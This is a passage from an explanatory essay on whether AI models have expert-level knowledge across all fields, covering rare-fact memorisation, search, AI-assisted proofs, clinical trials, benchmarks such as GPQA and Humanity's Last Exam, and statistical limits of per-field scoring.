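To test whether questions about obscure things are just harder, the researchers also trained a smaller model twice, once with the documents relevant to a set of questions and once without them. Without them, accuracy fell sharply on questions that had many relevant documents, which suggests that the documents made the difference. Extending the trend, Kandpal and colleagues estimated that a model would need about a quadrillion (a thousand trillion) parameters to do well on rare facts from memory. The models are old, but the cause of their dependence on repetition still applies.

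Training changes the parameters a little with each passage, and later passages can undo the change. In Allen-Zhu and Li's experiments, models' capacity to store facts fell to 1 bit per parameter when each fact appeared 100 times instead of 1,000. Adding seven parts of useless text for every part of useful text then cut the capacity for useful facts by a factor of 20. Labeling the useful text reduced that loss to a factor of two.

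Nguyen and colleagues found that, after a lot of training on random sequences, their largest one-layer model could memorise some new ones after seeing them once. But when they switched a model to a new set of sequences, it lost the old set. Putting back the earlier version of its feed-forward layers, which seem to store such associations, restored some of the lost sequences, so the new memories had apparently overwritten the old ones.

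Kalai, Nachum and colleagues (2025), in *Why Language Models Hallucinate*, also give a statistical reason to expect false answers about rare facts that follow no pattern, such as birthdays. If 20% of the birthdays in the training text appear there exactly once, they expect a base model (one that has been through only the first stage of training, on predicting text) to give false dates for at least 20% of birthdays. Many facts that appear only once suggest that many others don't appear at all. A base model that has learned how people write about birthdays will produce plausible dates for those too, and nearly every such date will be wrong. If further training teaches the model to reply that it doesn't know, the error disappears, but the model still has no answer.

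Newer models are much better on average, but the survey *Long-Tail Knowledge in Large Language Models* (Badhe, Shah and Kathrotia, 2026) describes how models still fail on rare, specialised, cultural and time-bound knowledge, and how common ways of testing hide these failures. *Incompressible Knowledge Probes* (Li, 2026) tested 201 models on about 1,300 questions of increasing obscurity, such as when an institution was founded or what a little-known computer scientist works on. Among models of known size, scores rose by about 16 percentage points with every tenfold increase in parameters. Release date made no measurable difference between models of the same size, although newer small models reason far better than older ones. Developers can apparently teach a model of fixed size to reason better, but haven't found a way to fit many more unrelated facts into it.

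The strongest models scored about 22 to 28% on Li's most obscure questions. Li put questions in this group partly because a leading reference model failed them, which partly explains the low scores. Some of the correct answers were lucky guesses.

### Looking the answer up

The highest closed-book accuracy on Artificial Analysis' *AA-Omniscience v1.1*, a current benchmark of specialist facts, is 68%. Search is the obvious way to answer the rest. The model writes a query, a search program returns documents, and their text is added to the model's input. The fact then needs to be in only one document the program can find, and it can be newer than the model. A model trained before November 2026 would answer from memory that the Riemann hypothesis is an open problem, and a single search could correct that answer.

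Many questions about rare facts are easy to answer with the right text at hand. Kandpal and colleagues found that people given the background text were most accurate on the questions with the fewest relevant documents, the opposite of the trend for models. Giving a model relevant documents also made it depend less on what it had seen in training. Some dependence remained because the search systems did slightly worse on topics with few documents.

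With tools, Grok 4 scored about one and a half times as high on Humanity's Last Exam as it did without them. The tools included both web search and running code, and the published scores don't separate their effects. Models have improved a great deal since then, so the comparison is better evidence that tools help than of how much they help today.

A model that can search still needs stored knowledge. Jackson, Keating and colleagues (2025), who introduced the AA-Omniscience benchmark, point out that a model has to understand the context and abbreviations in a question to search efficiently. Suppose a nurse asks about the maximum dose of "MS", which can stand for morphine sulphate or magnesium sulphate. A model that has stored only one of these meanings may find an accurate page about the wrong drug. A model also has to recognise when it needs to search. Jackson and colleagues note that models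 with a poor sense of their own limits use tools unnecessarily and fail to use them when needed.

People have the same difficulty. According to Artificial Analysis, experts with doctorates score 65% on the 198 hardest questions of GPQA, the science benchmark OpenAI cited for GPT-5, while skilled non-experts with web access score 34%. Guessing among the four options would give 25%. The gap exaggerates the difficulty because the designers selected questions that non-experts tended to miss, and many questions require reasoning as well as facts. Still, the web was of little use to people who didn't know what to look for.

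Search can only find documents that exist and are accessible. It can't find the number of people in Aquinas's hall if nobody wrote it down, or a company's internal records if they are private. The documents it does find may be wrong, and for an obscure fact there may be only one page, so the model has nothing to compare it with.

### Working the answer out

Some answers that nobody has written down follow from what people already know. Mathematical results from autumn 2026 are the best evidence that AI systems can find such answers, even where specialists have long failed.

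Prime numbers become rarer as numbers get larger. There are 25 up to 100, and mathematicians have a good formula for estimating how many there are up to any number *x*. In 1859 Bernhard Riemann proposed a hypothesis which implies that the formula is off by at most about the square root of *x* times the logarithm of *x*. Levent Alpöge, a mathematician at the AI company Anthropic, announced on 20 November 2026 that he had proved the hypothesis with Anthropic's model Claude, as Williams (2026) reported in *An Anthropic mathematician just solved math’s most famous problem*. The proof is 17 million lines long and written in Lean, a language for proofs that a computer can check. By the next day, independent mathematicians had confirmed its steps with several checking programs.

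Alpöge and Claude found the proof together. By his account, summarised in MoveTheNeedle.news' *AI-assisted proof of the Riemann hypothesis passes independent checks* (2026), he steered the search from a simpler setting towards one where two ideas might work together, and Claude made a crucial suggestion late in the argument. The proof is therefore weaker evidence about what Claude would have done if a user had just typed in the question. It also came without a paper explaining it, so it settles whether the hypothesis is true but does much less to explain why. A month earlier, AI had proved a weaker version, the quasi-Riemann hypothesis, and human experts had worked through that argument, according to Quanta Magazine's *AI Proved the Quasi-Riemann Hypothesis. What Happens Now?* (2026).

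OpenAI's models proved the local smoothing conjecture on 18 October, as the company reported in *Working with academic communities to build scientific understanding* (2026). The conjecture, which dates from 1991, concerns how sharply waves can focus. It implies other central conjectures, including Kakeya's, which concerns how little room it takes to turn a needle around. Human mathematicians had proved Kakeya's conjecture in three dimensions only in 2025, and the new proof covers every dimension.

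Within a few months, AI systems, or people with a great deal of help from them, had solved dozens of open problems, as djbinder (2026) wrote in *Quantifying the mathocalypse*. In *On mass-produced math*, Leech, Fraser and Grietzer (2026) looked at hundreds of results that OpenAI released on 6 October and found that only 21% were counterexamples, which can sometimes be found just by trying many cases.

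A specialist who says that nobody knows the answer is describing what people have found out so far. Whether the Riemann hypothesis follows from the axioms of mathematics has not changed since 1859, but nobody has found a derivation. The fact that no human knows an answer therefore does not mean that no system can give one. A system that answered an open question with a correct proof would exceed the claim of expert-level knowledge, yet an examiner whose answer key listed "unknown" would mark it wrong.

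More reasoning will not necessarily solve an open problem. According to Leech and colleagues, OpenAI had posed about 4,000 open problems to its model. The release of 6 October covered 372 of them, and the model completely solved 63% of those, or about 6% of all the problems posed. That is an extraordinary amount of mathematics for an average of roughly three hours of computing per result, and a longer run or a better model may solve more. But the halting problem shows that, for some kinds of question, no program can answer every case.

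Mathematics is also unusually well suited to reasoning, because all the premises are available at the start and a computer can check the result. Most facts about the world don't follow from other facts in this way. Li compared 30 pairs of models with and without extended reasoning and found that reasoning added 2.3 percentage points on average, with the largest gains on moderately obscure questions and none on the rarest. Reasoning seems to help a model retrieve a fact it has partly stored. If the founding year of a small museum was never in the training text, the model has nothing to derive it from.

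### Making new measurements

Many medical questions can be answered only by trying the treatment, even when people have plausible premises. In the 1980s, doctors knew that people who had many extra heartbeats after a heart attack were more likely to die. They also had drugs, encainide and flecainide, that suppressed the extra beats. It seemed to follow that the drugs would save lives, so many doctors prescribed them.

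The Cardiac Arrhythmia Suppression Trial, which began in 1987, tested the inference. The researchers first checked whether the drugs suppressed patients' extra beats, then randomly assigned those who responded to continue on a drug or take a placebo. They stopped this part of the trial in 1989 because more patients were dying on the drugs than on the placebo. According to the 1991 report in the *New England Journal of Medicine*, 63 of about 750 patients on the drugs died, compared with 26 in a placebo group of about the same size.

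Suppose that an AI system in 1986 had stored every medical paper and could reason without a time limit. It could have identified the inference as uncertain and perhaps listed ways the drugs might do harm. It could not have derived the two death counts, because they depended on how hundreds of damaged hearts would react, and nobody had recorded that. A detailed simulation of the heart would have had the same problem, since its builders would have needed measurements of how the drugs act on such hearts.

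An AI system can help find this sort of answer. It can propose the trial, calculate how many patients are needed and analyse the results, and in a laboratory it may be able to control the instruments itself. If the experiment is a chemical reaction that takes a minute, the user might hardly notice whether the system had stored the answer or measured it. But a trial of a drug meant to prolong life takes months or years, however fast the system computes, because researchers have to track how long patients live. Whether the system "can answer" the question then depends on how long the person asking is willing to wait, and on whether doctors and patients agree to the experiment.

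Researchers can shorten a trial by measuring something that changes sooner than survival does. This is sometimes reasonable, but they first need evidence that the quicker measure predicts survival under the treatment. The drugs did well on one such measure, the suppression of extra heartbeats.

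## What "expert level" means and how examinations measure it

An examination is a quick substitute for a slower measure of ability. The legal profession can't watch graduates handle cases for twenty years before deciding whether to let them practise, so it sets an exam that takes a few days. Long experience with human candidates shows roughly what a pass indicates about their later work, but there is much less experience with language models, and people also disagree about what the slower measure would be for them.

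### What people mean by an expert

The easiest definition to test is that a system has reached expert level when it scores as well as specialists do on questions from their own field. But a medical student who recently crammed for finals might outscore a surgeon with thirty years' practice who has forgotten most of the biochemistry. By this definition the student is the greater expert, although most patients would probably consider the surgeon more expert. The definition also makes the standard depend on how well specialists score. They averaged 65% on GPQA, so a system could match them while getting 35% of the questions wrong.

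After Altman compared GPT-5 with a PhD-level expert, the computer scientist Lance Fortnow (2025), in *What is "PhD-Level Intelligence"?*, defined that level as the ability to understand a well-presented research paper or talk in the field. Fortnow excluded stored facts because anyone can look them up. Many doctoral programmes test this ability in an oral examination on a list of papers.

Fortnow tested GPT-5 on a hard case, two recent papers about Dijkstra's algorithm, a standard method for finding the shortest routes through a network. One paper proves that the algorithm is optimal and the other that it isn't, but both are right because they concern different tasks. A version of the algorithm is the best possible way to list places in order of their distance from a starting point, but there is a faster method for finding only the distances. GPT-5's answers were more technical than Fortnow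 would have liked, but he thought it would probably have passed.

A reader of the post noted that the newer paper cites the older one, which makes the apparent conflict easier to resolve. Another said that oral examinations work for people because people can't remember a lot without understanding it. A language model stores far more than any student, so the same performance is weaker evidence that it understands. The definition also leaves out many people everyone would call experts, such as a midwife who never reads research papers.

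A doctorate also requires original research, which Fortnow treated separately. In September 2025 he had not been able to get any model to make real progress on an open question. Models have since made such progress in mathematics, with the proofs of autumn 2026. One of Fortnow's readers had suggested calling a system PhD-level if a supervisor could direct it through a thesis. If the supervisor asked it to extend a known result to a new case, the system would respond with the questions a bright student would ask and then write the paper. Alpöge's work with Claude on the Riemann hypothesis comes close to this description, though few supervisors would expect so large a result from a thesis.

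Producing new knowledge is still a poor definition of expertise in general. Most tax advisers have never made a discovery, and a proof about prime numbers is no evidence that its author can fill in a tax return. It is also unclear what success rate would count as expert. No human mathematician could match OpenAI's model on open problems, yet it failed to solve most of those it was given.

Employers usually care whether a person can do the job. Another of Fortnow's readers thought GPT-5 was as insightful as any good doctoral student in a half-hour conversation, but unable to work on one problem for months. A system like that would meet Fortnow's definition but fail one based on doing the job. The job-based definition is hard to apply when someone fails for reasons other than a lack of expertise. A professor of contract law who can't operate a firm's document software would do badly in her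 first week there, but no one would doubt that she knows contract law.

The claim of expert-level knowledge is about answering questions, so scores on a field's own questions are the most direct evidence for it. Questions about new papers are a useful addition because no textbook contains the answers. Proofs and finished jobs are less direct evidence, though they may be more valuable, because a system could produce either and still answer many questions wrongly.

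### GPQA and the outsiders with web access

David Rein and colleagues released GPQA, a set of four-option multiple-choice questions in biology, physics and chemistry, in 2023. They wanted questions that specialists could answer but clever outsiders could not, even with a search engine, so they described the test as "Google-proof".

Rein and colleagues hired people who had doctorates or were working towards them. One person wrote a question and explained the answer. A second specialist in the same field answered it and commented, the writer revised it, and a third specialist answered the revised version. Three people with similar training in other fields then tried it. They could search the web but not ask an AI assistant, and they spent an average of more than half an hour on each question. Writers earned bonuses when the specialists answered correctly and the people from other fields did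 not.

This is where the scores of 65% for specialists and 34% for outsiders come from. The specialists' score rises to 74% if we exclude errors they recognised as plain mistakes after reading the explanation. Guessing inflates all these figures. Someone who knows a share *k* of the answers and guesses blindly at the rest has an expected score of *k* + (1 − *k*)/4. A score of 65% then corresponds to knowing about 53% of the answers, and 34% to knowing 12%.

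Developers usually report results on the 198 questions of GPQA Diamond, the most demanding part of the collection. Artificial Analysis' *GPQA Diamond Benchmark* lists the specialists' 65% and the outsiders' 34% beside that subset, but those scores are for the whole collection. Rein and colleagues chose the 198 largely because both specialists had answered them correctly and most of the outsiders had not, so the specialists scored above 65% on them and the outsiders below 34%. In 2024 OpenAI obtained a fairer baseline by hiring people with doctorates to answer the Diamond questions afresh. They scored about 70%.

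GPT-6 Astra has scored 96.3% on GPQA, missing about seven of the 198 questions. In September 2026 Artificial Analysis (2026) removed the test from its overall index because models' scores were too close to the maximum to distinguish between them. Models have far surpassed specialists answering GPQA questions from their own field. This is strong evidence for the expert claim in three natural sciences, although each question came with four answers to choose from, which specialists consulted at work seldom have.

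### Humanity's Last Exam

Humanity's Last Exam covers many more subjects, and its organisers chose questions by testing them on AI systems instead of on people outside the field. The Center for AI Safety, Scale AI and the HLE Contributors Consortium (2026) describe the procedure in *A benchmark of expert-level academic questions to assess AI capabilities*, published in *Nature*. The contributors, mostly professors, researchers and people with graduate degrees, came from more than 500 institutions in 50 countries. The organisers offered $5,000 for each of the best 50 questions and $500 for each of the next 500, and anyone with an accepted question could become a co-author.

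Each question had to have one short answer that specialists would accept and a quick search would not find. The organisers excluded open-ended questions and matters of opinion. About a quarter of the questions are multiple-choice, with at least five options, and the rest ask for an exact answer, such as a number or a name. One asks how many paired tendons a small bone in a hummingbird's tail supports. Another gives a transcription of a Roman tombstone inscription in Palmyrene, an ancient Syrian script, and asks for a translation. Mathematics accounts for 41% of the exam, and the humanities and social sciences together for 9%.

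Contributors put each question to several of the strongest models of the time. A question with an exact answer advanced only if the models failed it, and a multiple-choice question only if they did worse on average than random guessing. The organisers logged more than 70,000 attempts, and about 13,000 questions met these criteria. Reviewers with graduate degrees in the relevant fields then commented on the questions and helped the writers improve them, which left about 6,000 candidates. The organisers and expert reviewers approved the final set from these candidates. They published 2,500 questions and kept others private to check whether developers had tuned a model to the public ones.

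At launch in early 2025, GPT-4o scored 2.7%, Claude 3.5 Sonnet 4.1%, Gemini 1.5 Pro 4.6% and o1 8.0%. DeepSeek R1, which took only the text questions because it could not read images, scored 8.5%. Later models scored higher: Gemini 2.5 Pro reached 21.6% and GPT-5 reached 25.3%, about the same as Grok 4 without tools.

In October 2026 Artificial Analysis (2026) replaced the exam in its index with HLE-Diamond, a refined set of 1,000 questions from the Center for AI Safety and Scale AI. Half mainly test reasoning, half mainly test knowledge, and 272 include an image, according to Artificial Analysis' *AI Model Evaluations*. The models answer without tools or answer choices, and another model checks their answers against the answer key, according to Artificial Analysis' *Intelligence Benchmarking*. Claude Opus 5.5 led with 68%, ahead of GPT-6 Astra with 64% and Claude Fable 5.1 with 60%.

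Opus and Astra both scored 78% on the reasoning questions, but on the knowledge questions Opus scored 58% and Astra 50%. This fits Li's finding that models have gained more in reasoning than in stored facts. Because scores differ by question type, a model's overall score depends on the exam's mix of questions. Astra would trail Opus by 8 percentage points on an exam with only knowledge questions, but tie with it on one with only reasoning questions.

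### What removing the solved questions does

Suppose specialists write 1,000 questions and a model answers 800 correctly. If the organisers throw out those 800, the model scores zero on the remaining 200, even though it could answer four fifths of the original questions.

The launch scores of Humanity's Last Exam need the same caution. Fewer than one in five of the 70,000 attempts led to a question that went forward. Some attempts were probably revisions of earlier ones, so this figure doesn't give the models' success rate, but they probably did much better than 8% on the questions that contributors first came up with. A low score after such a filter shows that specialists can find questions the model gets wrong, but not how often it would get a specialist's question wrong. The exam's organisers acknowledge that the low scores were partly by design. They explain that the scores were above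 zero because a model may answer the same question differently on another occasion, so models got some questions right in the exam that they had got wrong in the filter. For this reason they warn against reading much into small changes near zero.

Now suppose a later model answers 136 of the 200 remaining questions (68%). If it can also answer the 800 that the organisers threw out, it would answer 936 of the original 1,000. An improvement from 80% to about 94% on the original set would then appear as a rise from zero to 68% on the remaining questions.

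Some of that rise might not reflect any improvement. Suppose a new model also scores 80% on the original 1,000 questions but misses different ones. It would answer some of the 200 questions simply because they were chosen to fit the old model's gaps. If the two models' gaps were unrelated, it would answer about 160. The true effect is smaller, because real models learn from much of the same text and tend to miss the same things, and because several models had to fail a question before it could enter Humanity's Last Exam. But the effect still makes progress soon after launch look faster than it was.

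CritPt v2, a physics test, contains 70 research-level questions. For its index, Artificial Analysis dropped the 30 that seven leading models had solved in all five attempts and kept the other 40. GPT-6 Astra scored 72% on these 40. If it also solves the 30 easier questions, its score on the full test would be 84%. Both figures are valid, but 84% is closer to how often Astra can answer the kind of question physicists wrote for the test.

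A high score on a filtered exam is harder to dismiss than a low one, because the filter selected questions that were hard for models in 2024. To reach 68% on HLE-Diamond, Opus must have answered many questions of a kind that earlier systems got wrong. However, some of these questions may be easy for the right person. The filter also tends to keep questions with a wrong answer in the key, because a model that answers them correctly is marked wrong. *HLE-Verified* (2026) reported that eight models scored 7 to 10 percentage points higher on a corrected version. Developers can also see the public questions. Subtracting the launch scores from the 68% does not measure progress, because they come from different selections of questions.

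The organisers wrote that high accuracy would demonstrate expert-level performance on closed-ended academic questions, but not the ability to do research independently. That seems right for the subjects the exam covers well. But 41% of the original questions were in mathematics, so a system could get a high overall score even if it did poorly in classics.

### Which human the machine has to beat

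A specialist usually beats outsiders in only one field, so any comparison with "human experts" depends on how many experts take the test and which questions each one answers. The GPQA results can show how much this matters. Suppose a test has equal numbers of questions in biology, physics and chemistry, that everyone scores 65% in their own field and 34% in the others, and that experts in the same field make mistakes independently.

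| The human side | Expected score |
|---|---|
| One biologist answers everything | 44% |
| A specialist answers each question in their own field | 65% |
| Three specialists in the field answer, and at least two are right | 72% |
| Three specialists in the field answer, and at least one is right | 96% |

A system that scored 60% would be well ahead of any individual but behind the team of specialists. The last row is generous to the experts, because it assumes that somebody picks out the right answer whenever the three disagree. The last two figures are also too high, since an unusually hard or badly worded question will often mislead all three. GPT-6 Astra scored 96.3% on a different selection of GPQA questions, which is about level with even the last row.

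The *Nature* paper on Humanity's Last Exam contrasts models with "the expert human frontier", but its main results table lists only models. Two human scores can be estimated without giving anyone the exam. A team of all the question writers would score nearly 100%, apart from errors in the answer key, because each writer knew the answer to their own question. One person answering everything would probably score very low, because the questions cover more than a hundred subjects. Opus's 68% on HLE-Diamond falls between these two estimates, so it beats any one person, which is enough for Musk's weaker claim about graduate students.

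Testing the expert claim requires a comparison with specialists in the subject who did not write the question. For the question about the hummingbird's tail, this would be another expert on bird anatomy, who might well have to look up the number of tendons. Astra would already match such specialists on the knowledge half of HLE-Diamond if they scored 50%, but would still be far behind if they scored 90%. Without their scores, Opus's 68% is enough to rank it against other models, but not to establish whether it has reached the level of a specialist.

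Exam results also depend on which tools are allowed. One reader of Fortnow's post objected that language models make mistakes when they multiply long numbers. Another replied that most doctoral students would also fail if they had to do it in their heads, and that examiners let them use calculators. A closed-book exam compares what people and models can remember, but a specialist answering a client's question can also consult reference books, databases and colleagues.

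### Tests made from real work

Benchmarks based on professional work start from projects rather than questions. One of the broadest is *Agents' Last Exam* (Sun, Han and colleagues, 2026), by a team led from the University of California, Berkeley. The team asked more than 250 professionals for projects they had already completed, many of which had taken days or weeks. The tasks come from 55 fields in which people work largely on computers. The researchers gave them to AI agents, which are models that can operate a computer over many steps.

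Where possible, a program grades the agent's finished files by comparing them with the professional's. Many tasks have a condition that the agent must meet to score any points. In a machining task, for example, the agent scores zero if its instructions would make the cutting tool collide with something.

The best system, OpenAI's GPT-5.5 running in the company's Codex software, earned full marks on 24.0% of the roughly 150 public tasks. Claude Fable 5 in Anthropic's Claude Code did so on 22.0%. On the 38 hardest tasks, most systems completed none, and no system completed more than one. With partial credit, GPT-5.5 in Codex averaged 65% on the easiest group of tasks, 36% on a group chosen to cover every field, and 11% on the hardest.

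A system could fail such tasks and still be good at answering questions, like the law professor with the document software. Some evidence supports this, since about a third of the public tasks call for a program with windows and buttons as the main tool, and the agents often avoided it and wrote scripts instead. But Sun and colleagues sorted the failures of one system, Claude Opus 4.7 in Claude Code, by cause, and in about three quarters of them the agent had misunderstood the task or chosen the wrong approach. The researchers attributed these errors mainly to a lack of specialist knowledge. If they are right, many of the failures are evidence against the claim of expert-level knowledge, at least for that model.

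The low scores do not show that another professional would have done better. Each project's author supplied the reference solution and so automatically gets a perfect score, as question writers do on Humanity's Last Exam. A second architect or accountant, given the same files and the agents' limit of five hours per task, might also fail many of the tasks.

The GDPval benchmark compares AI models directly with people. As *ShellBench* (2026) describes it, professionals in 44 occupations and AI models do the same tasks, and experts choose the better result without knowing who produced it. Each task is also done by a person from the relevant occupation, which provides the comparison needed to support a claim of professional skill. Artificial Analysis ran a version with the same tasks in which judges compare pairs of results blind and the models receive Elo ratings, like chess players. These ratings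 rank models against one another, so a model's rank doesn't show whether it does better or worse than professionals.

Stronger models have appeared since the Berkeley tests. In November 2026, Hong tested six models on real tasks from the research organisation Epoch AI (*How good are Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra at real work?*, 2026). None met the standard Epoch expects of its employees, including the two models at the top of its general capabilities index. The test covers only one employer's work, but the judges knew what they would have accepted from a colleague.

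The Remote Labor Index, another benchmark from the Center for AI Safety and Scale AI, uses paid projects from freelance platforms. HCAMag's *Your AI agent isn’t as capable as you think, research finds* reports that the best agent completed 2.5% of the projects to a professional standard in late 2025, and that the figure was still under 5% by mid-2026. A few months later, the best model scored 68% on the refined version of the two organisations' academic exam. A few months of progress is unlikely to explain such a large difference. Exam questions have short answers, whereas a freelance client may reject a whole video or floor plan over one fault.

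Even a high score on work tasks would not show that a system could do a whole job. In *What do "economic value" benchmarks tell us?*, Brand and Burnham (2026) looked at the Remote Labor Index, GDPval and APEX-Agents benchmarks. They expect progress on these tests to go along with real usefulness, but they note that the tasks are well defined and relatively self-contained. In an office, somebody first has to notice a problem, find out what the client wants and collect the files.

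The choice of tasks also affects what a score can show. Kan, Megalaa and colleagues (2026), in *Evaluating Recent Model Releases on GDPx*, criticise GDPval and Agents' Last Exam for choosing fields by their share of the economy or from an official list of occupations. Their own benchmark has 206 tasks in 11 areas where they expect AI to matter most, such as chip design, biology and law. GPT-6.2 Astra came first. The benchmark is a sensible way to track the most valuable uses of AI, but it leaves out government and real estate, so a good score would be no evidence that a system can answer a question about planning permission.

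### The "robot lawyer"

The company DoNotPay promoted its subscription service as "the world's first robot lawyer". In September 2024 the US Federal Trade Commission (FTC), which polices deceptive advertising, announced a complaint alleging that the company had never tested whether its chatbot performed at the level of a human lawyer. The FTC also alleged that DoNotPay had not hired or retained any lawyers to check the quality of the service's legal work.

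DoNotPay settled the case, so no court ruled on the allegations. It agreed to pay $193,000 and to notify people who had subscribed between 2021 and 2023 about the limits of the service. The final order, from early 2025, bars the company from advertising that the service performs like a real lawyer unless it has evidence for the claim.

A high score on GPQA would not have supported DoNotPay's claims about its chatbot, because GPQA contains no law. A pass in a bar examination would have been more relevant, since people must usually pass one before they can practise law. But customers were paying for letters and court documents, and a person who passes the bar can still draft bad ones. The FTC's complaint points towards a more direct test, in which lawyers and the chatbot would prepare the same documents for the same customers, and other lawyers would judge them without knowing who had written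 which. A company would need a similar comparison in every field to have equally good evidence that its system is an expert in all of them.

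## Broad knowledge told apart from narrow competence

To test whether a system is an expert in everything, researchers have to measure both breadth, the number of fields in which it is competent, and depth, how competent it is in a given field. The natural way to record breadth is a profile that lists a score for each field. Developers more often publish a single average, which can be the same for very different profiles.

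### What an average hides

Suppose two systems take tests in 20 fields. One scores 80% in every field. The other scores 95% in 16 fields and 20% in the remaining four, so it also averages 80%.

| | Even system | Patchy system |
|---|---|---|
| Average score | 80% | 80% |
| Worst field | 80% | 20% |
| Fields at 70% or above | 20 of 20 | 16 of 20 |
| Fields at 90% or above | 0 of 20 | 16 of 20 |

The two systems would give equally many right answers to someone whose questions were spread evenly over the 20 fields, but few people ask questions that way. A tax adviser asks mostly about tax, so the patchy system would serve her better if tax is one of its 16 strong fields and far worse if it is one of the four weak ones. The patchy system is probably more useful to people who know which fields are weak, because they can take those questions elsewhere. Users who have seen only the average score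 will find the weak fields by getting wrong answers.

A single subject below doctoral level refutes Musk's "every subject, no exceptions", so the test of that claim is the system's weakest subject. For a looser claim, such as being an expert in most subjects, the test is the share of subjects above a threshold. An average fits neither claim because a high score in geology can offset a low one in pharmacology, and knowledge of geology doesn't help a patient with a question about a drug.

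The even system looks better with a threshold of 70%, but the patchy one looks better at 90%. A test of expert-level knowledge should set the threshold in each field at the specialists' own score, which differs from test to test.

All these measures also depend on how testers divide knowledge into fields. If they merged the patchy system's four weak fields into one called "ancient languages", its average would rise from 80% to 91% without the system learning anything. Merging a weak field with a strong one can hide the weakness altogether, and splitting a field can reveal one. *When Trivia Is Not Trivial* (2026) tested 30 language models on French quiz questions sorted by topic. The easiest topics for the models included cities of the world and Alan Turing, and the hardest included the cheeses of France and the tennis player John McEnroe. Most people would count all four as general knowledge,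 but a single score for general knowledge would hide these differences. Some of the gap may be due to the questions, since a quiz writer can ask harder questions about McEnroe than about Turing.

### How many questions a field needs

A profile needs more questions in every field than one might expect. If a system answers a share *p* of *n* questions correctly, the usual 95% margin of error is 1.96 × √(*p*(1 − *p*)/*n*) either way. For 25 questions and a score of 80%, the margin is about 16 points, so the system's true rate in the field could plausibly be anything from 64% to 96%. That range might include both a weak student and a leading specialist.

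Spinaci, Klic and Colavizza (2026), in *EduArt*, point out that the 2,500 questions in Humanity's Last Exam come to roughly 25 per topic, too few to diagnose strengths and weaknesses within a discipline. Most fields have fewer, because mathematics takes up 41% of the exam. That leaves about 1,475 questions for everything else, or fewer than 15 each if spread over a hundred subjects, which gives a margin of error of about 20 points. If the 1,000 questions of HLE-Diamond cover as many subjects, there are ten per subject, and a score like Opus's 68% would have a margin of nearly 30 points in each subject.

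The score for a whole exam is more precise. A score of 80% on 2,500 questions has a margin of error of only 1.6 points. An exam can therefore rank systems reliably overall but provide almost no information about whether one of them is an expert in, say, linguistics.

Small samples are especially misleading about the worst field. Suppose the even system, which can answer 80% of questions in all 20 fields, is asked 25 questions in each. By chance alone, its lowest score would most likely be about 64% and its highest about 92%. A reader who ignored the margins of error would wrongly conclude that the system had a weak field and a strong one. Very large gaps would still show up. If the patchy system scored 20% in a field, the margin of error would be 16 points, which would still leave that field far below the 95% of its strong fields.

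*Finding the Move Is Not Winning the Game* (2026), which tests AI agents at Chinese chess, shows the same effect in real results. Gemini 3.1 Pro scored 22% on all 119 positions. On random selections of ten positions, 95% of its scores fell between 3% and 43%. On random selections of 100, 95% fell between 20% and 24%, partly because any two selections of 100 from 119 share most of their positions.

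Testers need about 246 questions per field to bring the margin of error down to 5 points at a score of 80%, or 24,600 questions for a hundred fields. Humanity's Last Exam offered $500,000 in prizes and published 2,500 questions, or $200 per question. At that price, the hundred-field exam would cost about $5 million, not counting review or the fees of specialists who would take it for comparison. A leading AI company could afford that, but finding the writers might be harder, because few people could help write 246 good questions on a subject like Palmyrene inscriptions.

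A large number of questions is not enough to show broad knowledge if they all have the same format or cover one part of the field. Spinaci and colleagues gave twelve models 871 art history questions from Italian school exercises and American examinations. Six models came close to a perfect score on the multiple-choice questions. But Claude Opus 4.6, which exceeded 94% on multiple choice, scored 23.9% when it had to fill in blanks without a word list. Claude Sonnet 4.6, which also exceeded 94%, scored 6.2% when it had to find the wrong words in a text. These two formats had only 75 and 49 questions, but the drops are far larger than the margins of error. Strict marking may account for some of the drops, since more than one word can often fill a blank sensibly. Also, 668 of the 871 questions are about Renaissance painting, so even a perfect score would be weak evidence that a model knows about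 Japanese prints.

### Do scores in different fields rise and fall together?

Testers could use fewer questions if competence in one field usually came with competence in others, as it does to a degree among people. In 1904 the psychologist Charles Spearman reported that schoolchildren who did well in one subject tended to do well in the rest, which he attributed to a general ability he called *g*. His work led to factor analysis, a technique that looks for a small number of hidden quantities, called factors, that would explain the correlations between many people's scores on many tests.

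In the basic version, a person's score on a test is

*x* = *L*₁*f*₁ + *L*₂*f*₂ + … + *e*

where each *f* is the person's level on one factor and each *L*, called a loading, is how strongly the test depends on that factor. The last term, *e*, covers everything that the factors leave unexplained, such as a badly worded question. If *f*₁ were general ability and *f*₂ mathematical ability, an algebra test would have high loadings on both, and a history test would have a high loading only on the first.

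*Quantifying construct validity in large language model evaluations* (Kearns, 2025) applies this method to language models. Construct validity is how well a test measures the ability it is meant to measure. Two signs of it are convergence, when tests of the same ability agree with one another, and discrimination, when they agree less with tests of other abilities. If models' scores on one mathematics benchmark correlated no more strongly with their scores on a second than with their scores on a geography quiz, there would be no reason to infer a separate mathematical ability, and the benchmarks might only be measuring how good models are at benchmarks in general.

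Models that score well on one task tend to score well on others. Kearns describes two earlier analyses. Burnell and colleagues found an average correlation of 0.56 between tasks across 29 models, on a scale where 0 means no linear relation and 1 a perfect one. Ilić and Gignac used 591 models and found an average correlation of 0.73, with a general factor that accounted for 65.6% of the variation in scores. In Kearns's own data, covering 19 tasks, the average correlation was 0.64.

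Part of this pattern is due to size, since larger models tend to do better at almost everything. When Kearns removed the effect of parameter count, the average correlation fell to 0.48. A standard factor analysis of the scores produced one dominant factor, which accounted for 72% of the variation the tasks shared. Kearns's preferred analysis instead produced three sizeable factors, which accounted for 41%, 36% and 14%.

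Kearns argues that the dominant factor was largely a stand-in for size. Unlike the standard analysis, the preferred one adjusts for size, but it also rescales the scores so that a rise from 90% to 95% counts for more than a rise from 50% to 55%. Rescaling without adjusting for size gave almost the same three factors, with 41%, 37% and 14%. The rescaling therefore seems to explain most of the difference between the two analyses, and the number of general abilities that researchers find in a set of models depends partly on how they express the scores.

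A system can lack knowledge of whole fields even when there is a very strong common factor in scores across subjects. For example, three models might score 70%, 80% and 90% in chemistry and 10%, 20% and 30% in Sanskrit. The correlation is exactly 1, and one factor explains all the differences, yet all three models score poorly in Sanskrit. Factor analysis uses the differences between systems' scores, not how high the scores are. If every model scored zero in Sanskrit, there would be no differences to analyse, so the subject would have no effect on the result.

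The method also cannot detect a gap in a field that nobody tested. Kearns's 19 tasks mostly test reasoning and language. They include recognising sarcasm, keeping track of shuffled objects and answering questions about a table of penguins, but none covers law or medicine. Correlations between pairs of tasks also vary widely, which the average does not show. The correlation was 0.93 between the penguin task and a similar task about coloured objects, but only 0.11 between a task about sport and a puzzle about who is lying.

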